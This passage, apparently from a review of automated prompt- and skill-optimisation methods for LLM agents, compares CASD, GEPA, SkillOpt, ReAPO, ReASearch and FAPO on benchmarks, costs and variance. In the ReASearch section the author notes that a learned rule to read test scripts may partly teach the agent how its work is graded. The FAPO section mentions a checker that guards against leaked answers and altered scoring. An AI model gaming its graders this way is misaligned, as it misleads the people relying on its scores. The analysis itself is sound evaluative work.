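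The researchers classified all 816 tool calls from 24 of these sessions. The coding agent used 94 to look around the files, 184 to compute statistics across all the runs, 510 to read individual runs and 28 to write the skill. It usually alternated between counting and reading. One count showed that the target agent had called a lookup tool 284 times, and 123 of those calls were exact duplicates. Another showed that the target agent had made up an argument for an identity lookup in 16 of 50 runs.

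Singh and colleagues argue that counts of how often a mistake appears in the logs are more reliable than validation scores. A score on n validation tasks has a variance of σ²/n, while a count over a fixed set of logs is exact. But the logs are also a sample. If a mistake appears in 16 of 50 runs, its estimated rate is 32%, with a standard error of √(0.32 × 0.68 / 50), or about 7 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 45%. The counts also describe the agent's behaviour under the old instruction, so they can't measure whether a new rule will help, as a validation score does.

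Small batches also reveal common errors more often than the paper suggests. If an error occurs in 32% of runs, a random batch of three runs has a 69% chance of including it, and a batch of eight has a 95% chance. But a small batch can't show how common the error is, so the optimiser model has less basis for deciding which problem to fix first.

### A payment that no run made

One of the paper's examples comes from τ²-bench's telecom tasks. A customer has no phone service for two separate reasons, a problem with the device and an unpaid bill, and the agent gets credit only if it resolves both. The device problem is visible in any failed conversation, and CASD, GEPA and SkillOpt (another optimiser in the study) all wrote a rule for it.

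The billing problem is harder to find because the agent never called the payment tool in the 50 logged runs. A failed conversation shows what the agent tried, but a missing call is easy to overlook. A count across all the runs shows that the agent never takes payments, even though some customers need to pay before their service can be restored. Only CASD's instruction included a billing rule, and only the agent using that instruction solved this task.

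This is only one example, and a model that compared one failed conversation with the company's policy might also have noticed the unpaid bill. CASD also needed some hint that payment was possible, such as the tool's name or a billing rule in the policy. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't discover behaviour absent from the logs, but the payment rule shows that it can if the logs hint at that behaviour. If the logs contain no hint, new rollouts are more likely to reveal it.

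### Results when every method has the same data

The target model was GPT-5.4-mini with reasoning switched off, and it also simulated the customers. Each optimiser had the same pool of 35 to 50 tasks. GEPA, which revises an instruction after analysing a few runs, used this pool to find faults and to compare candidate instructions.

SkillOpt splits the pool into training and validation tasks. Its optimiser model reads successful and failed runs and proposes additions, deletions and replacements to a skill file. SkillOpt applies at most four of these edits per step and keeps the new version only if its validation score is strictly higher. The optimiser model also receives a list of rejected edits so it can avoid repeating them.

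The table shows accuracy averaged over three runs, on 40 held-out tasks for retail and telecom and 50 for the other two tests. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

| Test | Original instruction | CASD | GEPA | SkillOpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 56.7 ± 1.2 | 83.3 ± 2.3 | 74.0 ± 2.0 | 68.0 ± 2.0 |
| τ²-bench retail | 32.5 ± 2.5 | 40.0 ± 2.5 | 39.2 ± 7.2 | 38.3 ± 10.1 |
| τ²-bench telecom | 19.2 ± 5.2 | 39.2 ± 8.0 | 17.5 ± 4.3 | 25.8 ± 3.8 |
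| Spreadsheets | 39.3 ± 3.1 | 51.3 ± 3.1 | 60.7 ± 3.1 | 38.7 ± 2.3 |
| Average gain | – | 16.6 | 10.9 | 5.3 |

(SkillOpt used a different harness on ALFWorld, where the agent scored 58.7% before optimisation.)

CASD's lead over GEPA comes almost entirely from the telecom tasks. On the other three tests, the average gains were 15.4 points for CASD and 15.1 for GEPA. On the retail tasks, the two methods differ by one conversation out of 120.

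GEPA did not improve the agent's performance on telecom tasks. Its score was below the baseline by two conversations out of 120, which is too small a gap to show that it made the agent worse. Singh and colleagues suggest that GEPA overfitted because it selected instructions on the same tasks it learned from. GEPA was also limited to 120 scored runs, compared with thousands in its original experiments. Scoring the original instruction and one revision on all 50 telecom tasks would use 100 of those runs. However, extending the search to 240 runs produced exactly the same instruction.

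The standard deviations also measure different things. CASD's come from three separately written skills, each tested once, while GEPA's and SkillOpt's come from testing one instruction three times. They therefore give some idea of how much CASD's results vary between sessions, but not of how much another GEPA search would differ. CASD's skills were fairly consistent except on telecom. ACE's playbooks, which were also not tested before use, varied far more when researchers built several from the same tasks.

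### What validation data adds, and what it costs

Singh and colleagues then gave GEPA and SkillOpt a separate validation set. CASD's results stayed the same because it doesn't use one.

| Test | CASD | GEPA with validation data | SkillOpt with validation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | 40.0 ± 2.5 | 46.7 ± 8.0 | 38.3 ± 10.1 |
| τ²-bench telecom | 39.2 ± 8.0 | 15.8 ± 5.2 | 44.2 ± 5.2 |
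| Spreadsheets | 51.3 ± 3.1 | 56.7 ± 1.2 | 48.0 ± 2.0 |

According to the paper's abstract, CASD "remains ahead on two of four benchmarks". But its average score is highest only on ALFWorld, where the researchers did not rerun the other methods with extra data. The second benchmark appears to be telecom, where SkillOpt leads by five points, less than CASD's standard deviation. By that standard, GEPA's lead on retail would also count as a tie. If we reuse the earlier ALFWorld scores, the average gains are 16.6 points for CASD, 12.2 for SkillOpt and 11.4 for GEPA.

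GEPA failed on telecom a second time, which makes bad luck a less likely explanation. SkillOpt found an instruction that worked, but the search cost $74.70.

Producing one instruction for each of the four tests cost $6.40 with CASD (about $1.60 per session), $8.40 with GEPA and $142.50 with SkillOpt. The paper's claim of "over 22× cheaper" refers to SkillOpt, and CASD saves only $2 compared with GEPA. CASD's figure also leaves out the cost of the original runs. This omission is reasonable for a company that already has logs, but someone still has to score them, because every session relied on pass rates.

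The instruction also affects how many input tokens the agent processes in later conversations. With SkillOpt's telecom instruction, the agent processed 20.1 million input tokens in the final test, or about 168,000 per conversation. With GEPA's, it processed 11.9 million, or about 99,000 per conversation.

An optimiser that works from logs can validate its edits without new rollouts. *TeleTune* (2026) sets some logged runs aside and keeps an edit only if it raises a score computed on them. The system in *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026) also has a coding agent compute statistics across stored runs, but it edits a library of skills that the target agent can call, and the target agent keeps producing new runs.

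### Why SkillOpt did better in its own tests

SkillOpt had the lowest average gain when every method used the same data, but Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) report in *SkillOpt* that the method was best or tied for best in all 52 combinations of model, test and harness they tried. With GPT-5.4-mini, it raised the spreadsheet score from 36.1% to 47.5%, while GEPA reached 42.5%. In the CASD study, however, GEPA beat SkillOpt on spreadsheets by 22 points with the same data and by nearly 9 with validation data.

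The amount of data may explain part of the difference. On ALFWorld, Yang and colleagues tested each edit on 140 validation tasks. When Singh and colleagues restricted the data, SkillOpt had only 10 to 15 validation tasks. A single task then changed the score by about 7 to 10 points, so luck could easily decide which edits passed. In Yang and colleagues' tests with GPT-5.5, the spreadsheet score was 47.5% after training on one example, 69.0% with a fifth of the training set and 78.0% with all of it. Yang and colleagues also left the models' reasoning on.

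SkillOpt's published scores may be slightly too high. GPT-5.5's main results on three tests match the best scores from experiments with different settings, such as the number of edits per step. With the default settings, GPT-5.5 scored 77.5% instead of 80.7% on the spreadsheet test, and 61.3% instead of 66.9% on a set of mathematics questions. If the researchers chose the settings by test score, luck contributed to the higher figures. Even with the default settings, SkillOpt scored higher than GEPA on both tests.

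The skills also transferred better than PROMST's instructions did. A spreadsheet skill from GPT-5.4 raised GPT-5.4-mini's score from 36.1% to 45.5%, close to the 47.5% from a skill optimised for GPT-5.4-mini itself. It helped the smaller GPT-5.4-nano by only three points. A skill from the Codex coding harness raised GPT-5.5's score in another harness, Claude Code, from 22.1% to 81.8%. This may be because the skills describe how to work with spreadsheets, which is much the same in either harness.

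### Written rules in place of reasoning

A developer can also try to get better results by switching on the model's reasoning, which lets it work through a problem before acting but generates more text. Singh and colleagues compared this with using CASD's instruction with reasoning off.

| Test | No reasoning | CASD, no reasoning | Reasoning | Output tokens per task: CASD | Output tokens per task: reasoning |
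|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 56.7 | 83.3 | 71.3 | 800 | 3,700 |
| τ²-bench retail | 32.5 | 40.0 | 35.0 | 600 | 1,600 |
| τ²-bench telecom | 19.2 | 39.2 | 45.0 | 600 | 2,100 |
| Spreadsheets | 39.3 | 51.3 | 61.3 | 800 | 3,300 |

On ALFWorld, the instruction did clearly better than reasoning. On retail, it led by five points, which is less than the standard deviation of the reasoning score. The instruction's gain was 78% as large as the gain from reasoning on telecom and 55% as large on spreadsheets.

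The researchers' explanation is that a reasoning model often works out the same things on every task, such as which diagnostic check to run next. An instruction can state these once, but it can't replace reasoning about the details of a particular spreadsheet.

The reasoning scores came from an earlier round of experiments, and the spreadsheet score also came from a different harness. The token counts leave out the tokens used to read the instruction, which is 5 to 8 kilobytes long. The table has no results for reasoning and the instruction together, although a developer could easily use both.

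Results from other studies are mixed on whether optimisation helps models that already reason. *Compile as Hypothesis* found no improvement, but in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, GEPA made a DeepSeek reasoning model more accurate on mathematics problems and cut its average response time from 65.9 to 45.8 seconds. GEPA's instruction was to give only the final answer in a box. In the same study, SkillOpt accepted 3 of 20 proposed edits and did worse than GEPA.

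### ReAPO: one agent, five rounds of tests

Dumitrescu, Rusu and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity is Enough*, kept the tests but removed most of the search algorithm. In their method, ReAPO, one agent runs each round:

1. It tests the current instructions on the whole training set.
2. It keeps them if the score is at least as high as the previous best. Otherwise it usually restores the earlier version, unless the drop looks like noise.
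3. It reads the records of up to 15 of the worst results, groups the errors and works out which module's instruction probably caused them.
4. It rewrites the instructions for the next round.

ReAPO normally runs five rounds after the first test, then returns the version with the highest training score. On HotpotQA, with 150 training questions, this takes at most 900 rollouts.

On the six tasks from the original GEPA experiments, with GPT-4.1 Mini as both optimiser and target model, ReAPO and GEPA did about equally well on five. GEPA led on the sixth, the privacy task PUPA, by 93.0% to 91.4%. GEPA used 2.5 to 7.8 times as many rollouts as ReAPO and cost $64.50 in total, compared with $17.40 for ReAPO. With GPT-5 as the optimiser, ReAPO had a clear lead on three of the six tasks.

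The researchers also tested five business tasks in which an agent uses tools. GPT-5 was both the optimiser and the agent, and the two methods had similar numbers of rollouts. These are the scores on four of the tasks:

| Task | Original instruction | GEPA | ReAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduling meetings | 44.0 | 70.0 | 85.9 |
| Answering product questions | 83.7 | 73.3 | 92.6 |
| Looking up insurance claims | 57.3 | 90.3 | 80.2 |
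| Routing customer-support requests | 75.5 | 75.5 | 75.5 |

On the fifth, writing database queries, ReAPO led GEPA by 4.1 points. Neither method found a better instruction for customer support.

On the insurance task, an early revision of the instruction told the agent to give its answer as plain text instead of using the submission tool, so some runs ended without an answer that the program could score. ReAPO keeps only one line of revisions, and every later version contained the same mistake. GEPA can continue from a different candidate when this happens.

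ReAPO can edit only the instructions, so its gains come from better wording. How much the optimiser needs individual results and run records to find that wording depends on the model. When Dumitrescu and colleagues hid them, the HotpotQA instructions written by GPT-4.1 Mini scored 39.3% instead of 68.5%, while those written by GPT-5 still scored 66.8%. The researchers suggest that GPT-5 already knew the public benchmarks. It may also have inferred from the pipeline's structure that the second search query should look for something new.

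On the less familiar task of scheduling meetings, GPT-5 improved on the original instruction only when it had the records. A GPT-4.1 Mini agent scored 51.4% with the original instruction, 71.1% with the instructions GPT-5 wrote using the records, and 36.1% with those it wrote without them.

### ReASearch: the agent decides what to test

ReAPO's agent follows a fixed plan of rounds. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes ReASearch, a system in which the agent decides which tasks to run, when to retest a promising instruction and when to return to an earlier one. The agent sees full records from training tasks but only an overall score from validation tasks. It can analyse results with Python and keeps a file of lessons from the search. At the end, it may choose an instruction that didn't have the highest validation score, or write a new one.

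The target models made the same number of calls as with GEPA, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the optimiser for both methods.

| Test | Original instruction | GEPA | ReASearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 46.0 | 50.7 | 52.0 |
| GSM8K | 81.2 | 82.1 | 83.4 |
| HotpotQA | 63.0 | 65.8 | 67.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 35.6 | 42.2 | 53.3 |

The largest gain was on the terminal tasks, but the test had only 45 of them. The scores correspond to averages of 16, 19 and 24 completed tasks. GEPA's instruction contained separate procedures for eight named tasks, such as cracking a particular archive's password. ReASearch's instruction was much shorter and more general, which probably helped on new tasks.

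The instruction's most important rule was to find and read any test scripts before starting work. When the agent added this rule, the validation score rose from 34.8% to 63.6%. Its notes describe several tasks that it began to solve once it had read the test script and knew the required output. The rule is sensible for a project that comes with tests. But if the same scripts graded the task, the instruction partly taught the agent to look up how its work would be graded, and it would help less where no such file exists.

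Removing Python lowered the terminal score to 51.1%, or one task fewer, while removing the agent's memory lowered it to 48.1%. ReAPO's agent can't run code. These results cast some doubt on whether program-generated statistics explain CASD's success. Singh and colleagues didn't test their coding agent without code execution, or with only a few of the logged runs.

Only these four of ReASearch's 14 tasks involve rewriting an instruction. In the other ten, it edits programs or the code that trains a model. For example, it raised accuracy on an image-classification task from 63.5% to 84.0% by changing how the network was trained. Those gains show that an agent can manage a search, but not that it can improve an instruction's wording.

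### FAPO: changing the pipeline when wording isn't the problem

*FAPO* (Fully Automated Prompt Optimization; Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2026) lets Claude Code edit both a pipeline's instructions and its structure. After each test on the training tasks, one agent identifies the step where each failure began and judges whether new wording could fix it. The main agent then proposes a change, and another agent checks that it doesn't leak answers or alter the scoring. FAPO keeps the change if the validation score improves. It edits the instructions first, and changes the structure only if scores stop improving with new instructions and the failures seem to come from the structure.

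On HotpotQA with GPT-4.1 Mini, a rule to keep answers short raised the validation score from 39.2% to 65.7%, and a rule to always give an answer raised it to 70.3%. FAPO then attributed the remaining failures to missing documents, which those rules couldn't supply.

The researchers compared FAPO with GEPA on six tests, using three target models and three searches for each combination. FAPO scored higher in 15 of the 18 comparisons, and its average lead across all 18 was 14.1 points. The table shows FAPO's lead on each test, averaged across the three models, and what FAPO changed.

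| Test | What FAPO changed | Average lead over GEPA, in points |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Instructions | 6.5 |
| LiveBench-Math | Instructions | 9.4 |
| PUPA | Instructions | 4.2 |
| AIME | Instructions | −3.0 |
| HoVer | Added searches for evidence | 35.3 |
| IFBench | Added code to enforce formatting rules | 32.2 |

FAPO's average lead over GEPA was 4.3 points where it changed only instructions and 33.8 points where it changed the structure. About four-fifths of its overall advantage therefore comes from the two tests on which it could make changes that GEPA wasn't allowed to. Kassianik and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say the comparison isn't an exact test of fairness.

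The structural changes address problems that wording can't easily solve. On HoVer, FAPO increased the number of search rounds from three to four or five. On IFBench, a program can enforce a formatting rule more reliably than a model can follow it. But FAPO didn't find such changes in every run. With the Gemma model, its IFBench scores averaged 62.3% with a standard deviation of 28.8 points, so a developer who ran it once could get a score far from that average.

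In a separate experiment, FAPO could edit only the instruction for assigning software vulnerabilities to standard categories. On 827 test cases, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 76.1% for GPT-5, from 63.9% to 71.0% for a smaller security model, and from 71.0% to 73.0% for a reasoning version of that model. GPT-5's instruction grew from 4 lines to 23, mostly by adding conventions for choosing between similar categories. The smaller model's instruction shrank to 2 lines, because longer lists of rules made it less likely to return the category in the required format.
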